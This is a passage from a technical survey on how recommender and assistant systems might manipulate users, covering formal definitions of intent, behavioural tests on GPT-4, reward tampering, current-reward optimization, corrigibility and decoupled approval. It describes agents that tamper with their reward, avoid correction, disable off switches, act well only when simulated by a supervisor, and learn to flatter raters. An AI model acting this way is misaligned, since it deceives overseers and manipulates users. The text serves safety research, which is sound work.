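An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit still intended to kill. An agent also intends the means necessary to its goal. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a recommender that polarized its users as a means to some admirable end would still intend to polarize them.

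The second half of the last condition makes this definition much broader than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. In the costly case, the recommender would be better off if the user's tastes stayed broad. Under this definition, it still directly intends to narrow them if it can foresee that effect, because the varied item was less likely to narrow them. Almost any foreseen effect on a user would count as intended, since some other post would nearly always have been less likely to produce it. Ashton defends the clause by arguing that it reflects what courts do when they cannot observe what the accused was thinking. That reason is weaker for algorithms because, as Ashton also notes, people can inspect them.

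The law has a separate category for known side effects, *oblique intent*. In the standard example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber has no wish to kill the passengers but knows they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a result if the agent believes it is almost certain to follow from the action or from the outcome the agent is aiming at. The bomber therefore obliquely intends the deaths even if the bomb is unreliable. Ashton expects that algorithms are more likely to cause criminal harm as a known side effect than by aiming at it. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds oblique intent to two formal accounts of intent that compare utilities, in a form that does not require knowing the actor's utility function.

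Every version of the legal definition requires the agent to foresee the result. Ashton warns that this may exclude *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how much reward its actions lead to without explicitly predicting what they will do. Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a simulated recommender this way. It systematically polarized its users, but it stored only estimates of future clicks and made no predictions about anyone's opinions.

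### Intent as the reason for a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to structural causal influence models. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action when another action would become just as good if it, too, were guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

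Ward and colleagues mainly change which outcome an agent counts as intending, rather than which variable it intends to affect. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, an agent intends to bring about the best outcome its action might have. This works for a surgeon who performs a risky operation, because it implies that the surgeon intended the patient to live even if the patient dies. Ward and colleagues argue that it fails for a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Sleep gives the recommender its highest possible watch time, so the earlier definition implies that it intends the user to watch only when she is asleep, which it cannot bring about. The definition also implies that it does not intend her to watch when she is awake, although that is why it picked the video.

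Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing an outcome only in some settings of the exogenous variables, and they require the set of settings, like the set of variables, to be as small as possible. They can then determine whether the agent intended an outcome on a particular occasion. In the original two-click example, the recommender intends to narrow the user's tastes only on occasions when she makes the second click because her tastes are narrow, and not when she would have clicked anyway.

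They also prove that intent has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, which is a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. A designer who breaks every such path through a person's opinions therefore rules out both the incentive and the intent to change those opinions.

When a diagram is used to judge intent, it has to describe the world as the *system* represents it. Ward and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because in his own model the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Similarly, a diagram may describe a recommender and its users accurately but be wrong about what the recommender represents.

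### Covertness, harm and deception

Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation by intent, incentive, covertness and harm. They do not combine them into a single definition, because each is contested. A definition without intent would also cover a system that tries random actions early in training and happens to do something covert and harmful. But applying a definition that includes intent requires measuring it, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that or on how much intent is enough.

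A causal influence diagram can express some of these features better than others. The graph alone can rule out an incentive, but showing that one is present also requires the functions and probabilities. Establishing intent requires the same information about the system's own model.

A causal influence diagram can only partly capture harm. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and others, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Given a node for her welfare and a default action, this is an ordinary comparison of potential responses. But the modeller has to decide, outside the diagram, what counts as welfare and what the default should be. Some manipulation may also do good. For example, making people opt out of organ donation instead of opting in greatly increases registration by exploiting inertia.

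Covertness is the hardest to represent. A person may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that the same kind of ignorance matters in every context. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques, treats covertness as a useful proxy that can sometimes backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, without requiring harm. It uses the shift in users' beliefs to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter it. Such a shift shows that a conversation had an effect, but not that it was manipulative, since good teaching also changes beliefs.

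Deception is narrower than manipulation and easier to formalize. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that deceiving someone means intending to cause them to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Representing this in a diagram requires one node for the fact and another for the person's belief about it. The system deceives the person if it intends to cause the belief, by a criterion such as Ward and colleagues', and its own model contradicts that belief.

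A system can deceive a person with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop a friend boarding a plane and mentions some real, recent crashes. If the speaker knows that flying is safe and would not have mentioned the crashes to a friend who already thought it dangerous, the speaker is deceiving the friend. A system can also manipulate a person without causing any false belief, as when a recommender narrows a user's tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

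### Testing intent through behaviour

All these criteria depend on what the system represents and what it values, and neither is explicit in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based only on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had that effect, the system *behaviourally intends* the outcome.

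The behavioural definition provably agrees with the one based on the system's own model if two conditions hold. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it finds a best policy after every possible intervention. It must also abandon its original policy whenever an alternative becomes equally good. Without these conditions, almost anything that reacts to change can count as having intent under the behavioural definition.

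For the recommender, guaranteeing the outcome means giving it a user whose tastes will narrow no matter what they are shown. With the original numbers, a robustly optimal recommender then switches to the varied item. An experimenter could also remove the effect by using a user whose tastes stay broad regardless. The recommender switches in that case too, because the narrowing item now averages 1.1 clicks and the varied item averages 1.2.

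Neither test works in the popular-item case. The narrowing item scores higher both when narrow tastes are guaranteed (1.5 to 1.4) and when the effect is cut (1.3 to 1.2), so the recommender never changes its behaviour, even though it intends the narrowing by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. It behaves the same way in the costly case, where it does not intend the narrowing. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to fix the first click as well. Real systems have far more variables, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every relevant combination is infeasible in practice.

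The test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. An agent that had only seen coins at the far end of the level kept running to the end when researchers put a coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course to get the coin, which shows that it intended to get it.

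Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, counting a change in the meaning of its reply as a change of policy. In one demonstration, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. Under the behavioural test, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

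Another demonstration was closer to manipulation. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long, yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a good choice, but if the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. It therefore intended "banana" and not "apple". When the instructions added that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on, as expected if "monkey" was an intended means.

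The test gave a doubtful result in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues see two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it was in Louis's position and did not intend to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case it may have intended to teach him.

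The experimenter wanted to change one fact about the user, but the added sentence also changed GPT-4's information or goals. This problem will affect most tests on language models, because the usual way to hold a person's state fixed is to describe it in the prompt. These demonstrations show how the test works, but a handful of conversations are too few to establish how reliable it is.

### What a capable system must know about its environment

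Two theorems offer some hope of finding out what a system represents. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that can adapt to a large set of changes in its environment without retraining and perform close to optimally after each one. They prove that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. Their proof uses an algorithm that presents the agent with different mixtures of changes and records where its choice switches. Those switching points are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities, and the reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to optimal.

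Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only *unmediated* tasks, in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This includes diagnosing a patient but excludes changing a user's tastes to get clicks. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks where the agent changes its environment, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. If the result held for recommenders, researchers could extract a model of the user from one that adapted well enough.

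Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result that does cover actions with effects on the environment. Their agent accepts many different goals, each made up of a sequence of subgoals. Let $n$ be the longest sequence it can handle and $\delta$ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ of any transition in the environment to within

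$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to pick the one it is more likely to achieve, so a series of such choices narrows down the probability that an action produces a given change. If that probability is one half and the agent can handle 51 subgoals with a failure rate of at most 10%, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

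There are several gaps between this result and a verdict on manipulation:

- The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, and nobody can observe a user's beliefs directly.
- It applies to agents that take on many goals. A language model that follows instructions is closer to this than a recommender that only ever maximizes clicks.
- An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any model of the environment.
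- The recovered model may not settle which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, such as a user's mood and her opinions.
- A system can contain a model without using it to plan, and intent concerns the reasons for a choice.

The algorithm also recovers the true dynamics of the environment, whereas intent depends on what the system takes those dynamics to be. Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm would recover the system's own model if the system were competent by the standards of that model. This result assumes that the system has a model and acts consistently with it.

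### Recent attempts to measure intent

Other researchers measure how strongly an agent's behaviour favours an outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, defines an agent's *agency* over an outcome as the difference between the probability of the outcome under the policy that best achieves it and under the policy that best avoids it. The *intention quotient* places the agent's actual policy between those extremes on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-click example, the narrowing item always narrows the user's tastes and the varied item never does. The recommender's agency and intention quotient are therefore both 1 in all three cases in the table, including the one where the narrowing loses it clicks. The measure provides useful evidence that a system is steering towards an outcome, but it can't distinguish an aim from a reliable side effect.

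Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test (2026) assesses a system's general profile. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the test as drawing on American case law and philosophy to score a system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. For example, a system that can restate a goal but is easy to redirect scores low on purpose. A high score would make it more plausible that the system has intentions at all, but would not show that it intended a particular effect on a particular person.

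*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is unlikely to reveal the goals of language model agents. In principle, behaviour can identify a goal, but only if the agent observes everything relevant, maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can design those environments. The study therefore also looks for representations of the goal inside the model. To apply this approach to manipulation, researchers would have to find the system's representation of a user's beliefs or tastes, alter it directly, and check whether this changed what the system showed or told the user. Unlike adding a sentence to the prompt, a sufficiently precise alteration would leave the rest of the system's information unchanged.

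## Scoring the future by the preferences a user has now

Designers may not need to find out what a system intends if they can give it an objective that changing the person would not help it achieve. One proposal is *current-reward optimization*, in which a system evaluates every future outcome with the reward function it has when it makes its choice, even if that function later changes. Such a recommender would score next month's feed by the tastes its user has today, so making her easier to please would not raise the score.

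### Programs that can rewrite their own goals

The idea comes from research on self-modifying programs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the utility function that defines its goal. It makes a change only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function. A program whose goal is to win at chess would therefore not adopt a goal that every position satisfies, because it would then win fewer games. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that such an agent will not modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

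*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways for an agent to evaluate its own future. Its example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. It submits the command, since every position then gets a perfect score.
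- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that it will keep acting on that function. It is indifferent to the command, because it does not foresee the effect on its later moves, and so it might submit the command by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees how a new one would change its play. It does not submit the command.

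In 2016, Everitt and colleagues favoured the realistic agent because the ignorant one might damage itself. But they also noted that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its goal.

### The change of objective

In the 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues apply these ideas to reinforcement learning. They write the reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is a set of *reward parameters* that determine what the system gets rewarded for. The parameters can change from one step to the next, either because the user updates them or because the system interferes with them. At time $k$, a standard system chooses its action to maximize the expected value of

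$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last time step. A current-reward system maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The new objective differs from the standard one only in the index on $\Theta$. In the standard system's diagram, one path runs from the first action, $A_1$, through the next state, $S_2$, to the reward, and designers want the system to use this path. Another runs from $A_1$ through the next reward parameters, $\Theta_2$, so the system may also gain by changing what counts as success. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a possible consequence, in which a system able to overwrite its own reward would also gain by stopping people from switching it off or undoing the change. Under the new objective, every reward that matters to the first action depends on $\Theta_1$, which the system cannot influence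 because those parameters were already in place when it acted.

But at the next step the system will choose by $\Theta_2$, which may require it to undo what it has just done. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this. A system can *plan around* the change, like the realistic agent of 2016, by predicting that its later actions will serve $\Theta_2$ and taking that into account now. Or, like the ignorant agent of 2016, it can *ignore* the change and choose its first action as if all its later actions would still serve $\Theta_1$.

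### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. Both parameters have tiles on the grid, and stepping on a tile flips the sign of its parameter. Another tile represents the user, who wants diamonds and no rocks. When the agent steps on that tile, the diamond parameter becomes +1 and the rock parameter −1. The parameters start out reversed, so the agent is at first rewarded for rocks and penalized for diamonds.

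A standard agent gets the most reward if both parameters are +1. It can achieve this by stepping on the diamond tile once and then keeping away from the user. It then pushes everything into the goal area.

An agent that plans around changes to its objective judges everything by the initial parameters. If it met the user, it would later remove the rocks and bring in diamonds, which is a bad outcome by those parameters. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. It does not tamper with its reward function to get a higher score, but it also avoids having a mistaken reward function corrected.

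An agent that ignores such changes also sets out to gather rocks. It assumes it will keep gathering them whatever happens to the parameters, so it has no reason to walk around the user. It steps on the user's tile, the parameters change, and from then on it gathers diamonds.

| Agent | Final reward per rock | Final reward per diamond | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 | +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
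| Plans around the change | +1 | −1 | Rocks |
| Ignores the change | −1 | +1 | Diamonds |

The last agent meets the user because the user is on its route, not because it seeks correction. It would have no reason to go to a user in a far corner. Similarly, it might step on a parameter tile if one were on its route.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment in a similar grid, where the agent could push a word that determined whether rocks or diamonds earned reward. There were more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent soon learned to tamper with the word and got more reward. A current-reward agent left the word alone and did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it would gather, and the current parameters determined which estimate it maximized. Diamonds were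 the correct goal from the start, so the experiment tested whether the agents would tamper with their reward, not whether they would accept correction.

### What the guarantees assume

The 2021 results depend on three assumptions, each of which rules out certain arrows in the diagram:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can inspect it. The agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.
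- The reward function is *uninformative* about how the world will develop. This fails if the user's updates reveal facts about the world, since the agent might then tamper with its reward function to learn from the user's reaction.
- The reward function is *state-based*, meaning that it scores states of the world and not the reward parameters that the agent will have in them. This fails if one of the agent's goals is to have a particular goal.

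For an agent that plans around changes to its reward function, Everitt and colleagues need all three assumptions, and even then they can show only that it has no reason to influence that function except to preserve it. The reason to preserve it comes from a path from $A_1$ through $\Theta_2$ to the next action $A_2$, then to $S_3$ and the reward.

For an agent that ignores changes, the private and state-based assumptions alone support a stronger conclusion, that the agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function at all. Its objective treats $A_2$ as if it would serve $\Theta_1$, which removes the path through $A_2$. The agent also assumes that it will never observe later parameters, so it has nothing to learn from them. The two assumptions exclude the only other routes from $\Theta_2$ to the reward, which run through the world or directly into the score.

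### Accepting correction without ignoring damage

Some learning algorithms ignore interference even though nobody designed them to. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen actions are not always carried out, for instance because a supervisor overrides them. They proved that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. *Evolution strategies*, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, take the interference into account.

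Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning and evolution strategies on two grids. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent disables its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives it a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while evolution strategies disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions ignores harmful interference as well as correction, unless the designer can choose which of them it treats as part of its environment.

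A third test shows why designers might still prefer the ignorant kind of agent. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy, then intervened in the real task if the simulated agent had exploited a flaw in the reward. The agent trained with evolution strategies learned to do the task properly in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it, which made the flaw obvious.

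Q-learning ignores only interference with its own later actions. Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that also used Q-learning, and it polarized its users because its reward came from their actual clicks.

More recently, Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposed a way for a system to foresee updates to its goal and still accept them. The system gets the power to refuse any update at no cost. Its reward for an action is then the value the action would have if it refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts:

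$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1).$$

Here $Q_G$ is the expected total reward under the original goal $G$, $a_0$ is an action combined with refusal, and $a_1$ is the same action combined with acceptance. The system maximizes only this immediate reward. It has no reason to take a detour that lowers its reward to prevent an update it could refuse without loss, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. It gets the bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it does not gain by provoking one. Hudson tested this on a grid where agents had to pass tiles that could shut them down. The intended behavior was to disable only the unauthorized tile. Agents trained with the new objective did this at a high rate, while agents trained in other ways almost never did.

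Hudson's method makes a system accept changes to its goal but leaves in place any reason the goal gives it to change the user. In the two-click example, the system still narrows the user's tastes if $G$ counts actual clicks.

### A frozen model of the user

The agent on the grid can look up its reward parameters and apply them to any future it considers. Nobody can do that with a person's tastes, so a recommender needs a substitute. The separate user model that Everitt and colleagues propose in *Agent Incentives* can serve as one, with its predicted clicks as the reward. If the model stays fixed, the diagram looks like this:

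```
 (original opinions) -----> (influenced opinions)
          |                        ^
          v                        |
 (model of opinions) .....> [posts to show] ------> <predicted clicks>
          |                                                 ^
          '-------------------------------------------------'
```

The posts still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from her influenced opinions to the score. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions under the graphical criterion. It does have one on the predicted clicks, so it still tries to show her posts she would like.

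Suppose the user in the two-click example has broad tastes when designers train the model. The model predicts that she will click on the varied item with probability 0.6, on the narrowing item with probability 0.5, and on the second item with probability 0.6, whichever item she saw first. The varied item now scores higher, with 1.2 expected clicks to 1.1. Under actual clicks, the narrowing item scored higher, 1.3 to 1.2, because it raised the probability of the second click to 0.8.

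This works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click on. If designers train it on records of whole sessions, it may learn that people click more after a narrowing item. It would then predict 0.8 for the second click, and the system would choose the narrowing item again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it by itself.

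### When the reward function is a human mind

The private assumption is plausible for numbers stored in a computer but much less plausible for a person's preferences, because people act on them. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, the next state of the world depends on the person's cognitive state as well as on the system's action. The private assumption rules out the arrow from the cognitive state to the next state of the world.

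The frozen click model avoids this problem in the simplest case, because its score depends only on the posts and the model. But the user can affect a real feed in many ways, such as by deciding when to stop scrolling. Suppose that narrow tastes give the user in the two-click example a 50% chance of staying for a third item, and that the frozen model predicts a click on it with probability 0.6. The narrowing item now earns 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.4 predicted clicks, compared with 1.2 for the varied item. The model still accurately records her original tastes, but the recommender again gains by changing them, because the change can keep her scrolling for longer.

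A designer could close this route by scoring a fixed number of posts. The user might also follow new accounts, which would change the posts available to show her, and the designer would have to close that route too. This is feasible for a system whose score can depend only on its own output, but not for an assistant that is supposed to help Alice eat well, because its score has to depend on what she eats, which depends on what she wants. Even if the assistant were scored by her present preferences, it could gain by changing her later ones. Alice might welcome that, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

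The state-based assumption is also doubtful for people, who often have preferences about their own preferences. Alice may want to stop craving fast food. If the frozen model includes that wish, the score depends directly on her future cravings, and the system has an incentive to influence them.

Current-reward optimization also does not stop a system from feeding false information to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to have arrived. Similarly, an assistant that scored Alice's health from a food diary could raise its score by making the diary show a healthier diet than she actually eats.

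### The costs of keeping preferences fixed

Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar objective they call *initial reward*, which scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. They show that it can go wrong even if the system knows those preferences perfectly.

A user's initial preferences may be bad for them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants and then optimizes for that. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may encourage them, although he might otherwise have come to question them. The chatbot would then be preserving a mistaken preference in a person, much as the agent that is mistakenly rewarded for rocks protects that reward.

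A user's current preferences may also be the result of earlier influence. In another example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he would never want to see before he believes in them but always wants to see once he does. If designers record his preferences after he starts believing in them, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he later loses interest.

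A system can even push someone away from the preferences it is optimizing. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, and by his initial preferences it should. Once he is a poet he hates it, but an assistant that optimizes those initial preferences should still keep him at it.

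In this last case, the kind of incentive matters. Carroll and colleagues count an incentive to influence preferences whenever every optimal policy makes them develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, even if the difference is a side effect. If Derek's dislike of poetry is only a consequence of writing it, the assistant gains nothing from the dislike and has no instrumental control incentive on it. If he had to change his preferences to become a poet, the change would be a means to a higher score. Derek is equally miserable in both cases, but only the second contradicts the guarantee, because it violates the private assumption.

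A frozen model will also contain errors, and a recommender that maximizes predicted clicks will tend to exploit them. Suppose the model predicts a click with probability 0.9 for an unusual kind of post that the user would click on only one time in ten. A recommender that learned from actual clicks would soon stop showing such posts, but one that learned from the frozen model would fill her feed with them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

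### Does refitting bring the incentive back?

Updating the model of the user's preferences from time to time would address these objections, because errors would not last and the system would not keep serving preferences the user no longer has. But if the system's posts have changed the user's tastes, the new model will include those changes. Whether the system gains by causing them depends on how it evaluates the period after the update.

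Suppose the recommender now chooses both items, and designers refit the model between them. The second item can be general or niche. The original model predicts a click with probability 0.6 on the general item and 0.4 on the niche one. If the user's tastes have become narrow, the refitted model predicts 0.8 for the niche item, which makes it the better choice. The table shows the expected score for each first item.

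| How the recommender evaluates the second item | Varied first | Narrowing first |
|---|---|---|
| By the original model, ignoring the refit | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| By the original model, planning around the refit | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| By the refitted model | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If the recommender ignores the refit, it has no incentive to change the user's tastes. If it takes the refit into account when planning, it has an incentive to keep them as they are, because a version of the recommender refitted to narrow tastes would choose an item that the original model rates at only 0.4. It would give up as much as 0.2 expected clicks on the first item to prevent the change, even if the user would have welcomed it. If the refitted model scores the second item, the objective is the standard one again, and the recommender has an incentive to narrow the user's tastes.

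The guarantee therefore holds under refitting only if training never rewards the system for its scores under a later model. Developers could break this condition without noticing. Suppose every version of a recommender optimizes only the current model, but the company compares versions by their total scores over many refits and keeps the best one. This process works like an evolution strategy and favours versions that happen to make users easier to predict or please.

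Refitting can also let preferences drift even when the recommender has no incentive to change them. An item chosen on its own merits may still narrow the user's tastes as a side effect. The next model is then fitted to those narrower tastes, and the recommender starts catering to them. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he may tell the system again that he wants to see them, so retraining it would not help.

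Everitt and colleagues discuss two alternatives that let a system anticipate updates without benefiting from them. It can treat the user's true preferences as a fixed unknown and use her feedback as evidence about them, or it can score outcomes by the preferences she would have had if the system had followed a harmless default policy. They also suggest combining either method with an agent that ignores changes to the learning process itself. The user could then replace the method if it began to cause problems, and the system would not resist.

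## Decoupled approval, in which the action rated is not the action taken

Current-reward optimization needs a reward function that a system can apply to any future it considers. A system that learns from a person's ratings has no such function. It has to act before it is rated, and its action may change the person who rates it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. Training on her answers could teach the assistant to make her easier to satisfy. The paper's remedy is *decoupled approval*, in which the assistant takes one action and the user rates another.

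### Ratings that the system can corrupt

Uesato and colleagues set the problem in a *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*, which adds an exchange with a person to each step of an ordinary one:

1. In state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$.
2. The system also submits a *query* $k$, on which the person's true feedback is $\delta(s, k)$.
3. The system receives a possibly corrupted version of that feedback, $\tilde{d} = c(s', k, \delta(s, k))$.

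The corruption function $c$ depends on $s'$, the state that the action produced. If the assistant's last action put the user in a good mood, her mood is part of $s'$ and can affect the number she types in.

The feedback here is *approval*. Each query is an action the system might take, and $\delta(s, k)$ is higher for actions that the person would rather it took. A reward scores what happens at one step, whereas approval already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. A visit to the dentist, for example, would earn a low reward on the day but high approval. A system that learns from approval can therefore choose the action with the highest approval in each state without planning ahead, which is called *myopic* optimization. A myopic system has no reason to set up opportunities for tampering later, but it can still gain by tampering with the rating it is about to receive.

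No algorithm can learn from ratings if the corruption can take any form. If some action made the user answer "10" to every question, her ratings would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that the corruption is *additive and query-independent*:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

The amount added, $c_{s'}$, can depend on what the system did but not on which action the person is rating.

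In ordinary training the query is always the action taken, so $k = a$. A myopic system then learns to choose the action with the highest value of $\delta(s, a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s, a]$. If some action corrupts the ratings enough, the system will choose it even if the person disapproves.

### The algorithm and its proof

Decoupled approval is a small change to *policy gradients*, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods. The system's policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each action a probability, which depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$. Each step of training goes as follows:

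1. Observe the state $s$.
2. Sample an action $a$ and a query $k$ from the same policy $\pi_\theta$, independently of each other.
3. Carry out $a$.
4. Receive the rating of $k$, which is $\tilde{d} = \delta(s, k) + c_{s'}$.
5. Update the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde{d}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

In the last step, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $k$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. A high rating makes the system more likely to choose the action the person rated, whichever action it took.

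Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with a safer but impractical procedure, in which the system describes every action to a person and waits for a rating before carrying it out. The action can't corrupt its own rating because it hasn't happened yet. Decoupling has a similar effect without making the system wait.

They prove that the corruption has no effect on the average update. Substituting the rating into the update splits it into two terms:

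$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{d}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s, k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The first term is the update that the system would get from uncorrupted ratings. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on the action and the gradient depends on the query. Because the system samples the two independently, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

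$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The last factor is always zero. The probabilities of all the queries add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The second term is zero, so only the uncorrupted update remains. The factorization fails in ordinary training because the action that determines the corruption is also the one whose probability the update changes.

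The result holds on average, so any single update can still push the policy the wrong way. It also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will end up with the best policy. For a system that mixes two fixed policies, Uesato and colleagues prove a weaker property, that the expected update never lowers the true approval.

### Honest advice and flattery

Suppose an assistant can either give honest advice, which has a true approval of 1, or flatter the user, which has a true approval of 0. A flattered user adds 3 to every rating she gives. Under ordinary training, honest advice gets a rating of 1 and flattery gets 3, so the assistant learns to flatter.

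Suppose the assistant uses decoupled approval and currently flatters with probability $p$. Whichever action the user rates, there is a chance $p$ that the assistant has just flattered her, which adds $3p$ to the average rating. The table also includes a case in which flattery raises only her ratings of flattery.

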